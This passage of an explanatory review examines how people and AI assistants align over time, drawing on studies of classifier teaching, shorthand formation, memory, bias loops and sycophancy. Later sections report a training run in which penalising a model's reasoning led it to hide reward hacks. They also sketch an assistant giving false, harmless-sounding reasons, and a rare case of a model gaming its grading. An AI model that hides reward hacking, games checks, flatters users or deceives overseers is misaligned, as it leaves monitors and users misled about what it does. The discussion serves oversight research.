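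A similar problem affects the scout game. The scouts learned more from people who saw explanations, so the scouts' beliefs were closer to the true weights in those groups. A commander who assumed the scouts understood everything, and reported the true weights as their beliefs, would therefore have scored better there. But this can't easily explain why people with full explanations did better than people with brief ones, because the scouts learned about equally well in both groups. The comparison between full and brief explanations is better evidence that people learned something about the machine, though it should be repeated because its p-values were between 0.02 and 0.03.

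### Systems that use language models

Language models can produce new examples that reveal where a person and a classifier disagree. In *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024), 18 people taught a classifier to sort either customer reviews by topic or sentences from stories by emotion. They could decide for themselves what each label meant. The system, MOCHA, learned readable rules from their labels. For example, one rule classified a review as being about a product if it contained "delicious" or "good".

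OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote sentences that matched such a rule but probably belonged under another label. For example, it might change "Breakfast was delicious" to say that breakfast was "good but overpriced", which is about price. The new sentence shows the user that the rule is too broad, and the user's label corrects the rule. One participant found that the classifier's rule for "sad" matched any mention of a person. After more labels, a narrower rule appeared that matched words like "weep" followed by a noun.

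Participants tried each of three versions for 25 minutes. The full version highlighted what had changed in a sentence and which words might mislead the classifier. With it, people labelled about 85 items on average, compared with about 70 in the versions without highlighting. They also felt they had learned more about the data and had more control, though they didn't find the work less demanding.

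The most interesting result is that the classifiers seem to have learned what each user meant by a label, as the mail user would want. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For reviews, participants agreed with each other at 0.67 and with their own classifiers at 0.76. For emotions, the figures were 0.41 and 0.87. The closer agreement with their own classifiers is partly expected, because each classifier had learned from the person it was compared with. The evidence that people learned comes from their own ratings. The study also can't show what the ability to correct the system added, because every version accepted corrections.

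In a faster task, hardly anyone sent messages to the AI. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people cook burgers with an AI partner in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. The partner used GPT-4o mini to plan and communicate. The final analysis included 68 people in four groups, in which both sides could send messages, only the person could, only the AI could, or neither could. Each person played three games with a partner that tried to infer their intentions and three with one that didn't.

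The scores below are based on each person's best game with each partner:

| Who could send messages | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 179.0 |
| Only the person | 172.1 |
| Only the AI | 169.1 |
| Both | 164.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that two-way communication made teams perform worse, but the result is less clear than that. The gap between the top and bottom groups is smaller than the standard deviation within any group, and each group had only 16 to 18 people. Most of those who could send messages sent fewer than one per game. They had to stop controlling their cook to click on a message, and many said this extra work hurt their performance. Most people who could receive messages found it hard to pay attention to them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the burden of having to communicate under time pressure than about what people and AI systems gain from explaining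 things to each other.

People mostly judged the AI by what it did. They felt it understood them when it took on complementary tasks instead of repeating theirs. The AI that inferred people's intentions made them feel better understood, but it didn't significantly improve the team's score. The same ability had raised the average score from 115.5 to 136 in earlier tests with a simple program in place of the human player, so simulation was again a poor guide to results with people.

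Explanations helped in the scout game, perhaps because the commanders had time to read and reply. The mail user also has time to explain what "urgent" means.

Other researchers let people edit a language model's written reasoning before it gives an answer. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), 16 people used both Hippo, a system that displays the reasoning as a tree, and a version that displays it as ordinary text. The researchers asked how well people could control and make sense of the reasoning. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) had a final sample of 80 people, who checked answers from the open model Llama 3.3. When they corrected a step, the model rewrote the later steps. One group saw reasoning designed for users, and the other saw standard reasoning.

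Both experiments compare ways of presenting the reasoning, and all participants can correct it. That design makes sense for choosing an interface, but it can't show how much people gain from being able to make corrections. Each edit also applies to only one answer.

Editing the reasoning also helps only if the text affects what the model does next. *VERS* (2026) tested a related idea without human participants. Its method describes a reasoning model's internal state in words, lets someone edit the description, and converts the edit into a change to that state. At points where the model rarely expressed doubt, an edit that added doubt raised the share of next paragraphs that began by expressing doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. At points where the model nearly always expressed doubt, an edit that told it to continue lowered that share from 96.5% to 74.2%. Random changes of the same size had little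 effect. The edits shifted the model's behavior in the intended direction, but most of the time it continued much as before.

### Which direction has the better evidence?

The experiments differ in how well they test each direction:

| Experiment | Did people understand the AI better? | Did people's input change the AI usefully? |
|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | Yes, though they had a list of the important words during the test | Yes, when the classifier used a short list of words |
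| Yuan and colleagues | Yes, especially with full explanations | Yes, and explanations made their replies more informative |
| Chen and colleagues | They predicted it better, but it was following their own rules | It moved towards their rules but became less accurate on its original kind of data |
| The MOCHA study | They felt they had learned more about the data, but nobody tested whether they could predict the AI | The classifiers largely adopted each person's use of the labels |
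| Zhang and colleagues | They felt that they understood the partner that inferred their intentions better | Hardly anyone sent messages |

The evidence is stronger for the direction from user to AI, partly because changes in a model are easier to test than changes in a person's understanding. Researchers can run a classifier on the same messages before and after a correction. Repeating a test with people is harder because they remember the messages, get tired and may be predicting a system that has changed in the meantime.

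In this group, only Zhang and colleagues switched each direction on and off separately. Their design would be more informative if people had time to explain themselves, if the prediction test covered the original system as well as the corrected one, and if the study ran for longer. The longest session in this group took about 90 minutes, but it may take weeks for the mail user to receive the message that shows what the assistant has misunderstood.

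## Can two-way interaction keep both sides aligned over time?

The mail user and the assistant may agree about "urgent" in January and disagree again by March, because an update has changed the assistant, the user has changed jobs, or the assistant has lost track of what they settled. A single session, such as the game in which the commanders and robot scouts moved closer to agreement, can show that two sides reach agreement but not that it lasts.

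### A two-line model

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, helps to separate reaching agreement from keeping it. Suppose the user and the assistant each have a threshold, on a scale from 0 to 10, for how pressing a message must be before it counts as urgent. The user's threshold p is 4 and the assistant's threshold m is 8, so the assistant leaves out many messages the user wants to see. In each round, the user moves a fraction a of the way towards the assistant, and the assistant moves a fraction b of the way towards the user:

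new p = p + a(m − p)

new m = m − b(m − p)

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that each round multiplies the gap by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, every gap is 60% of the one before:

| Round | User | Assistant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 5.92 | 7.36 | 1.44 |

Both thresholds end up at 7. The user has moved three points and the assistant only one, but the assistant should have moved more if the user is the authority on what "urgent" means. Agreeing on 7 also doesn't make it a sensible threshold.

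The model leaves out noise, a changing world and misread messages. If new kinds of mail push the thresholds apart by 0.4 points every round, the gap settles at 0.4/(a + b), or 1 point, instead of closing. If the two sides also stop adapting to each other, the gap grows by 0.4 points a round. Noise, such as a careless click, makes the gap fluctuate.

If the user consistently misreads the assistant's threshold as 2 points higher than it is, the user's threshold ends up 1.5 points above the assistant's, and both keep rising by 0.15 points a round. Because the gap stays constant, measuring it alone would miss the rise.

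### When an update changes the AI

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a doctor who works with an AI for a year and learns that she can trust its advice on elderly patients. If an update makes the AI worse on those patients, even while making it more accurate overall, she will keep trusting its advice on them.

Updating an AI can make it more accurate but leave its user with worse results. Suppose a mail assistant sorts 80 of 100 messages correctly, and the user has learned where the other 20 tend to be and checks them. The updated version sorts 90 correctly, but 8 of its 10 errors are on messages that the old version got right. The user still checks where the old version made errors, so they catch 2 errors and miss 8, whereas before the update they missed none.

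The 2019 paper found that updated models aren't automatically compatible with what users have learned. It adds a compatibility term to the training loss, so developers can choose how much performance to give up for better compatibility. The method is easiest to apply when every case has a right answer, as in diagnosis. It is less clear what compatibility would mean for a chatbot that writes free text.

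An update also seems a good time for model reconciliation, since the developer can compare the old and new versions to find the cases where they differ. The assistant could report only the changes that would surprise this user, such as "I no longer treat messages from your bank as urgent". A user who has kept a few dozen test messages can rerun them after every update without relying on the developer.

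### When the user's standards change

The user's idea of "urgent" can shift even if the assistant stays the same. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw this kind of shift while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria for judging a language model's output. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what those criteria were. The researchers call this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the specific outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them down in advance.

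Criteria drift can be an improvement. A user who sees a week of sorted mail and realises that automatic reminders shouldn't count as urgent now has a better definition of "urgent". But a user who gets tired of correcting the assistant and starts to accept its choices has also changed their standards. Both users' labels change, so the assistant can't distinguish the two cases from the labels alone.

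People who build applications on language models face the same problem on a larger scale. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners, who described an endless cycle of finding unexpected cases and editing their instructions. One had spent two months doing nothing but adjusting prompts. Lee and Kahng's answer is to let the instructions and the test cases grow together:

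1. The system suggests inputs that the current instructions may not settle clearly.
2. The user marks a wrong output and explains briefly why it is wrong.
3. The system generates similar cases for the user to label, to see how far the reason applies.
4. The user revises the instructions and compares the model's outputs before and after.
5. The labelled cases stay in the test set, so later revisions have to pass them too.

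In a controlled study with 16 people, those who used this workflow wrote more detailed instructions, with explicit boundaries and examples, than those who used a baseline system. They also built larger test sets, and their revisions changed the model's behaviour more consistently.

A test set that only grows can become outdated when the user's preferences change. If the user decides in March that reminders aren't urgent, an assistant that follows the new rule will be marked wrong on reminders labelled urgent in January. The system would need to bring old cases back for review, as FRANK does when a new label conflicts with an earlier one. A short lab study can't show whether people would keep such a test set up to date for months.

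### What an assistant's memory preserves

An assistant that remembers everything the two sides said may still lose track of what they agreed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that could apply to the mail user. An assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches. In one version the user accepts, and in another the user changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it without asking only if the user accepted the offer, but its memory may contain the same note, "decline sales pitches", in both versions.

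The researchers wrote 160 scenarios of this kind and placed them in simulated histories of 18 sessions spread over several months. They checked pairs of cases that differed only in the user's response. An agent passed a pair if it acted on the accepted proposal and asked before acting on the ignored one.

Four language models were each tested with four memory systems. The best combination passed 23% of the pairs, slightly below the 25% that tossing a coin to decide between acting and asking would pass on average. When given the full conversation history, the models passed only 3% to 14%. Ordinary memory tests don't reveal this problem. One combination scored 0.75 on a standard test of keeping facts about the user up to date, yet passed only 11% of the pairs.

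More information sometimes made things worse. When the researchers gave one agent the text of the assistant's earlier proposals, it carried out 53% of the ignored proposals, up from 26%. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal worked better. It raised the share of pairs passed from 9% to 34% for one model and from 7% to 41% for another, but a third model stayed near zero.

Agreements can also have conditions, such as "only during tax season". The researchers checked whether an agent acted when the condition held and asked when it didn't. The best result was 43%, from a model with the full history. Telling models how to act on a proposal's status made two of them slightly worse at this.

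The researchers' remedy, Grounding Layer, records the status of each arrangement and checks it before any consequential action. It improved results in every setup they tested. The histories were artificial and the models were small and fast, so the best current models may well do better. But the main lesson probably applies to shared meanings too, so a profile entry that defines "urgent" should record who proposed the definition, whether the user accepted it, and when it applies.

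### Do people and language models develop a shorthand?

People who keep talking about the same things find shorter names for them. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, give the example of a patient who first asks a nurse for a medicine by describing its purpose and its small blue bottle, and a week later just says "back meds". The short name works only because both remember what it refers to, so shorthand is a useful sign that two sides still share a meaning.

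Researchers study this with reference games, in which one player describes a picture and the other has to pick it out from a set. The same pictures come back in later rounds. *From partners to populations* (2021), a paper on how people form conventions, notes that messages between people become much shorter over the rounds.

Hua and Artzi tested five models in a game with sets of four pictures, each of which came up six times. People's descriptions got shorter as the game went on, and GPT-4 interpreted them almost as well as human listeners did. But when GPT-4, Gemini and Claude gave the descriptions, they used more words over time. They produced a stable shorthand only when explicitly instructed to shorten their messages and reuse earlier words.

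Those models are now old, but newer ones had similar trouble with human partners. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs played 50 rounds with ten tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes. The players took turns describing and choosing, and after each round they saw whether the choice was right.

| Pair | Accuracy at first | Accuracy by the end | Words per description by the end |
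|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

GPT-5 could settle on stable descriptions with a copy of itself, so the difficulty lay in pairing it with people. People tended to use analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 listed shapes and angles. When describing a figure to a person, GPT-5 was also no more likely to repeat wording that had worked than wording that had failed.

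Jones and colleagues tested whether style was the problem by telling GPT-5 to use analogies and keep its descriptions short. Its messages became as short as those between people, and accuracy improved a little, but human-AI pairs still did much worse than human pairs. The researchers suspect that people and the model interpret the pictures differently. If so, the two sides first need similar representations, which imitating the way people talk won't give them.

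In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let two players talk freely, so they could ask questions and clear up misunderstandings. In each of four rounds, one player described 12 baskets in order and the other tried to put them in that order. When both players were people, accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. Some people who had tried asking clarifying questions gave up.

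Part of this collapse had little to do with meaning, because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. It also kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. The researchers had turned off its extended reasoning so that it would reply quickly, which may have hurt its performance. Without extended reasoning, pairs of GPT-5.2 models fell from 92% to 77%, but with it they stayed between 83% and 100%. But the researchers ran each of these extra tests only once or twice, and never with people.

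They also paired GPT-5.2 with models from other companies, and most of these pairs got about half the baskets right or fewer in the last round. This evidence is thin, but it raises a further worry that, after an update, a shorthand the mail user built up with the old model may not work with the new one, even if the new one can read the whole history.

#### Training models to form a shorthand

Training seems to work better than instructions. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentions something again in fewer words. They trained two open models to prefer the shorter wording for later mentions and the full wording for first ones. In a word-guessing version of the reference game, one model's messages shrank by 26% over six rounds, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and the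 other's by 14%. People's messages got down to 17.3 characters. The listener in these games was another language model.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had one model write four descriptions of a picture and a second model guess which picture each one meant. They then trained the first model to favour the shortest description that led to a right guess. In games with human listeners, the trained model's messages about photographs became 41% shorter while success rose by 16%. For tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%.

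Both parts of the reward, success and brevity, mattered. Messages about photographs grew 7% longer when the researchers rewarded only success, and an AI listener did little better than guessing when they rewarded only brevity.

This is the best evidence that a model can build a shorthand that people understand. But the model gave all the descriptions, so people could learn its names for things but not propose their own. Each game also lasted only 20 turns, with the whole history available to the model, and nobody checked whether the names still worked a week later.

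*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that AI agents can succeed in such games without forming agreements specific to their partner, so success doesn't prove that a pair has its own shorthand either. The mail user could check by trying a phrase like "the usual Thursday thing" on a fresh copy of the assistant. If the copy also understands it, the phrase didn't depend on the user's history with the assistant.

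### Limiting how far each side moves

If an AI and its user keep adapting to each other, either may end up far from where it started, and the user may absorb the AI's bias. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, propose Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA), which lets both sides adapt but limits how much each can change.

The test used a navigation task in which an AI moves through an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles but sees only the 3-by-3 area around it. Its partner, a neural network standing in for a person, sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a direction or a number. The pair has up to 80 steps to reach the goal. The partner garbles some of its messages and only occasionally changes its behavior in response to the AI.

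The budgets enter the training loss as two penalties, one for the AI (A) and one for the simulated human (H):

λ_A · max(0, D(π_A, start_A) − τ_A) + λ_H · max(0, D(π_H, start_H) − τ_H)

Here π is a side's current policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions and messages. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far these probabilities have moved from the starting ones. A side incurs no penalty until D exceeds its budget τ. The budget limits the total distance from the starting point, not the size of each step.

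In the threshold example, a strict budget of one point each would stop the user at 5 and the assistant at 7, leaving them 2 points apart. A budget keeps each side from being pulled too far, but it can also prevent agreement.

BiCA reached the goal in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 70.3% for a version in which only the AI adapted. Li and Song also report a 46% gain in synergy and 23% better robustness in unfamiliar conditions. These figures need some care:

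- **Synergy:** the 46% is the relative rise in a combined score, from 56.3% to 82.2%. The score mixes how well the team performs with how different its two members are, so it can rise without better teamwork.
- **Robustness:** the paper has no table of results to support the 23%.
- **Success rate:** when Li and Song varied the system's settings one at a time, every version succeeded in only 3% to 16% of episodes. It is hard to see how this fits with 85.5%.

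The comparison also doesn't isolate mutual adaptation, because the one-way version lacked several other parts of BiCA, including its learned message system. A budget is still a useful idea, but the experiment is weak evidence that it works. It is also hard to apply to people in the same way. Training can penalise a simulated partner, which is a neural network, for changing too much. With a human user, a developer can only limit how much the assistant changes and how hard it pushes the user. Li and Song acknowledge that they used no human participants and didn't study long-term adaptation.

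### Studies that last days or weeks

Few studies follow real users for more than a day, and many of those that do are short. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a study of how people and an AI agent come to agree on what the agent may do alone, had 10 people use the system for an hour on each of two consecutive days.

The largest study here, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships every day for five days. One group's model remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the person's survey answers, and the third group's had no personal information. In all three groups, people's views of the AI's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it. But personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information. The study did not measure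 whether people and the model came to mean the same things by their words.

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed users of an emotional-support agent for 14 days. Their opening accounts of what had happened became 3.37% shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter over the two weeks. The average helpfulness rating rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. This looks a little like the way messages shorten in reference games, and the researchers link it to people's growing familiarity with how the agent responds. But people may also write less because they are bored or have learned that detail makes no difference. Helpfulness ratings can't show whether the shorter accounts still get the meaning across, as a listener's choices do in a reference game.

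Longer contact doesn't necessarily bring people and chatbots closer. *Private Etymology* (2026), which proposes ways for an AI to reuse symbols it shares with a user, cites a study in which 118 people talked to a chatbot seven times over three weeks. They enjoyed it less as the weeks passed, and feelings of friendship stayed low. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) followed 110 people who used a new chatbot for several weeks. Both studies examined the relationship between user and chatbot rather than shared concepts.

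These studies show that people change how they write to an AI and how they feel about it over days or weeks, but not whether two-way explanation keeps a person's concepts and an AI's matched for that long. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, found only seven works in which both sides adapted to each other, and almost none that tested whether the adaptation made them work better together over time. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) argues that researchers should track how people's interpretations change from one episode to the next, but nobody has applied its framework to a new case.

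A simple study could test this. Once a month, the mail user could label some new messages and relabel some old ones without seeing the earlier labels, while the assistant sorted the same messages again. Changed labels on the old messages would show which side's judgments had changed. If both sides still agreed about the old messages but not the new ones, the mail would have changed. Comparison with a second group of users, who could read the assistant's explanations but not correct it, would show how much users' corrections contribute.

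## Can a person and an AI come to agree on something false?

Suppose the mail user has a tax payment due in 10 days. The user thinks it is due in 12 days, but the assistant has misread a letter and thinks it is due in 30. After a short exchange, the user mostly gives way and they agree on 28. Their disagreement has shrunk from 18 days to zero, but the user's error has grown from 2 days to 18.

If p is the person's belief, m the machine's and t the truth, then

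|p − m| ≤ |p − t| + |m − t|

The gap on the left can never be larger than the sum of the two errors on the right. If the person and the AI are 18 days apart, at least one of them must be wrong, but if the gap is zero, both could still be wrong by any amount, as long as they make the same error.

Model reconciliation can lead a person and an AI to agree on something false. Under this method, an explanation succeeds once the robot's plan looks best on the commander's updated map, whether or not that map is accurate. If the robot has mistaken a shadow for debris, a successful explanation passes that mistake on to the commander.

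The gap between an AI's predictions and a person's behaviour can also close because the person changes, even if the AI learns nothing. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people chose between taking one box and taking two in each of five rounds. After each round they saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the outcome. When the AI predicted two boxes every time, people increasingly took two, so its predictions became more accurate although it hadn't changed. In the standard version of this puzzle, a prediction of two boxes leaves the more valuable box empty, so some people may have learned that taking two earned more. But anyone who looked only at the rising accuracy would have thought that the AI was learning to predict the participants.

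*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* found a similar warning sign among auditors of outpatient mental health services who had begun to work with an AI's recommendations. On items where an auditor agreed with the AI up to 90% of the time, the auditor passed about the same share of cases as before the AI was introduced. On items with higher agreement, pass rates often rose or fell sharply. Very high agreement may therefore mean that the AI has influenced the auditor, though the comparison doesn't show whether the new pass rates were better or worse than the old ones.

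### When the person absorbs the AI's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a small bias from people to a machine and back. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers then answered "sad" for 65% of new sets.

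Bias here means the number of percentage points by which "sad" answers exceeded 50%. To find out why the bias had grown, they trained the same kind of classifier on other labels.

| Labels used in training | Bias in the labels | Bias of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, except for a slight lean towards "sad" | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 3 | 15 |
| Random, with a slight lean towards "sad" | 3 | 50 |

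The noisier the labels were, the more the classifier exaggerated their lean toward "sad". If the labels have nothing to do with the faces, the classifier matches them best by answering "sad" every time, which agrees with 53% of them. Similarly, a mail user who labels newsletters almost at random, but marks slightly more than half of them urgent, could end up with an assistant that marks them all urgent.

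In the last step, 50 new people did the task with the classifier. They judged each set, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own, which they did in 33% of the cases where it disagreed with them. The answers they gave before seeing the classifier's also shifted. These were "sad" 50% of the time when they worked alone, 51% in the first block of trials with the classifier and 61% in the last.

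People who instead saw other people's answers showed no significant change. But those answers were less biased than the classifier's, so Glickman and Sharot ran two more versions in which they lied about the source. When people saw the classifier's answers but believed they came from a person, their own "sad" answers rose from 51% to 55%. When they saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI, their own "sad" answers rose from 49% to 55%. Both the AI's stronger bias and the label "AI" seem to have contributed.

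A second experiment had 120 people estimate what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going to the right. One algorithm overestimated this by about 25 points, and people who worked with it went from overestimating by 0.6 points to overestimating by 2.7. Another algorithm, which was always correct, reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Relative to people's starting performance, the two algorithms influenced them equally, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

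The researchers also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed White men. Asked to pick the likely financial manager from six faces, people chose a White man 32% of the time before looking at these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

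One common safeguard is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Participants in the first two experiments did this, but it didn't protect them because they picked up the bias gradually from earlier cases. The mail user could likewise decide for themselves whether each message is urgent and still drift towards the assistant's idea of urgency over a few months.

But the experiments tested the two halves of a loop separately. Different people took part at each stage, the classifier never learned from the last group, and nobody could ask it for reasons or correct it. In a two-way system, users' objections might slow the drift, but explanations might speed it up, since in several experiments they made people more willing to follow wrong advice.

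Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the bias lasts. Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that people in their earlier work kept making a biased AI's errors when they later made decisions without it. Those people diagnosed a fictitious disease from the colour of most of the cells in a picture, which people could do well on their own. The new paper used the same task to test whether warnings help. Participants classified 60 samples, with a biased AI's advice in most groups, and then 25 more alone.

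In the first of three experiments, 175 students learned either that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. The first two messages contain the same information, but students who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the bias. A general warning that AI systems can be mistaken or biased also helped. Still, in the third experiment, people with the AI's help made more errors than people without it. These follow-up experiments tested the same idea as Glickman and Sharot's with a different task, which makes it less likely that the effect depends on faces or moving dots.

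The best reply to this worry is that people learn from accurate systems too. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that a simulated AI could strengthen people's stereotyped choices or reverse them, depending on its own pattern of bias. An AI's influence can therefore correct a person's mistakes as well as spread its own, so the aim should be to find out which is happening, not to stop the AI from influencing people.

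### When the AI adopts the user's mistake

A user can also pass errors to the AI. Suppose a scammer writes, "I'm holding your parcel until you reply", and the user marks the message urgent because someone seems to be waiting. An assistant that learns from this will mark the next scam urgent too. In a milder case, the people who edited CoExplain's rules made the AI less accurate on its original kind of data.

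In these cases the user's input changes the system, whereas a sycophantic AI may agree with the user only in what it tells them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, examines how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. According to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, the paper found that sycophantic answers were common across the leading public models. These answers could make people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or to repair it, yet they increased people's trust in the AI, preference for it and dependence on it.

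False agreement is a problem for any system that learns from its users' approval, because people prefer the answers that cause it. Asking users whether they trust the AI won't reveal the problem.

Memory could make things worse. Suppose the mail user complains about the colleague with the contract, and the assistant agrees that the colleague is being unreasonable. If it then saves "messages from this colleague are rarely urgent" in the user's profile, one moment of flattery will affect the sorting for months.

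Dohnány et al. call the more serious form of this "bidirectional belief amplification". They argue that a chatbot's tendencies and a person's cognitive biases can reinforce each other over long periods of use. In vulnerable users, this may strengthen harmful beliefs, deepen a perceived relationship with the chatbot and increase isolation. They propose this as a framework and did not measure how often such loops occur or whether personalisation strengthens them.

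To test whether a long history with a user makes an assistant more sycophantic, a researcher could put the same question to an assistant with months of history and to a fresh copy, then ask both again with the user's stated opinion reversed. An assistant that changes its answer to match the opinion is being sycophantic. If the one with the history does this more often, the history is probably the cause.

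Li and Song attribute sycophancy partly to one-way alignment, in which developers treat people's views as fixed and train the AI to fit them. An AI that is also supposed to change people's minds would have less reason to agree with everything they say. This is a fair argument for two-way explanation, but it works only if the AI's disagreement is judged by some standard other than the user's approval.

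### When feedback changes only the explanation

A user who objects to an explanation wants the system to change its behaviour, but the system may learn only to explain itself differently. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a clear example at Google. A penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works towards an answer.

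Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. During training, words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

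If the 26% also applies to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

This happens because a model gets the most reward by taking a shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose the shortcut earns a positive reward r and mentioning it incurs a penalty c. A model that takes the shortcut and mentions it gets r − c, one that takes it silently gets r, and one that does the task honestly but fails gets nothing.

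The same thing could happen with the mail assistant if its developer trained it on users' reactions to its explanations. Users would click "thumbs down" when it gave "ASAP" as its reason and "thumbs up" when it wrote that someone seemed to be waiting. The assistant could satisfy them by always giving the second reason while still sorting by "ASAP", and they would wrongly believe they had corrected it.

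The comparison with Google's run is weak for three reasons. The penalty there acted throughout training, whereas one user clicks a few times a week, although a company that pools the reactions of millions of users would create much stronger pressure. The shortcuts in Google's run also earned a reward of their own, but the mail assistant gains nothing by relying on "ASAP" if users correct its labels as well as its reasons. Finally, in a system like CoExplain, where the displayed rules become the network, changing the explanation also changes the decisions.

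In another respect, the comparison may understate the risk. A model uses its written reasoning to reach an answer, so changing the reasoning can hurt its performance. But it can write an explanation after it has already decided, and then a false explanation doesn't affect the answer. The problem can also occur in simple models. When Dembinsky and colleagues corrected the highlighting of simple image classifiers, the highlights moved to the right place but accuracy hardly improved.

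Google responds by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite this run as an example of why. A similar rule would suit two-way systems. Developers can use a complaint about an explanation to find messages that the assistant probably gets wrong, then train it on the correct labels for those messages. This puts no pressure on the assistant to make its explanations pleasing, and developers can see whether the complaint had any effect when they next test the assistant's behaviour.

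### When the AI doesn't cooperate

Talking with an AI is a poor way to investigate it if the AI is working against the person questioning it, because it could steer the conversation away from the important topics. This is one reason Kim and colleagues prefer direct inspection to agentic interpretability for high-stakes work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals. Some deception might be impossible to detect from a model's inputs and outputs alone.

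An AI can be uncooperative without having goals of its own. A company might train a mail assistant to promote messages from shops that pay the company, and to give harmless-sounding reasons when users ask why. A user could question it for hours without learning about the payments.

Kim and colleagues reply that dialogue can be combined with inspection. They imagine "open-model surgery", in which researchers switch parts of a network off or turn them up while the model explains what is changing. They compare this to brain surgery on patients who stay awake and talk so that the surgeon can locate important functions. For the mail assistant, researchers might turn down a component that seems to detect paying shops. If the shop's message then drops out of the "urgent" folder, but the assistant says that the sender never mattered, its explanation conflicts with the evidence.

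Such a conflict is informative, but it doesn't prove deception. Language models often describe their own workings wrongly without any motive to mislead, so an honest model might fail the test, and a deceptive one might pass if the researchers changed the wrong component. Most of the evidence comes from the intervention, and the conversation mainly helps researchers decide where to intervene. Kim and colleagues also argue that a long interrogation makes it harder for a deceptive model to stay consistent. This seems less convincing for a model that can refer back to the whole conversation, which a human suspect cannot do.

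In 2025, Kim and colleagues thought that most advanced models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted people to learn from these models while that remained true. More recent evidence is mixed. According to Dragan and Popa, Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. A model with this skill could presumably hide more from anyone who relied on its reasoning.

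### Which side should change?

When the mail user and the assistant disagree, the usual answer has been that the assistant should change, because the user decides what "urgent" means. But some disagreements about the mail are not about what a word means.

| Disagreement | What should settle it |
|---|---|
| Do automatic reminders count as urgent? | The user's decision |
| Is the colleague really waiting for a reply? | The colleague's answer |
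| When is the tax payment due? | The tax authority's letter |
| Does the assistant still rely on "ASAP"? | Tests on messages with and without the word |

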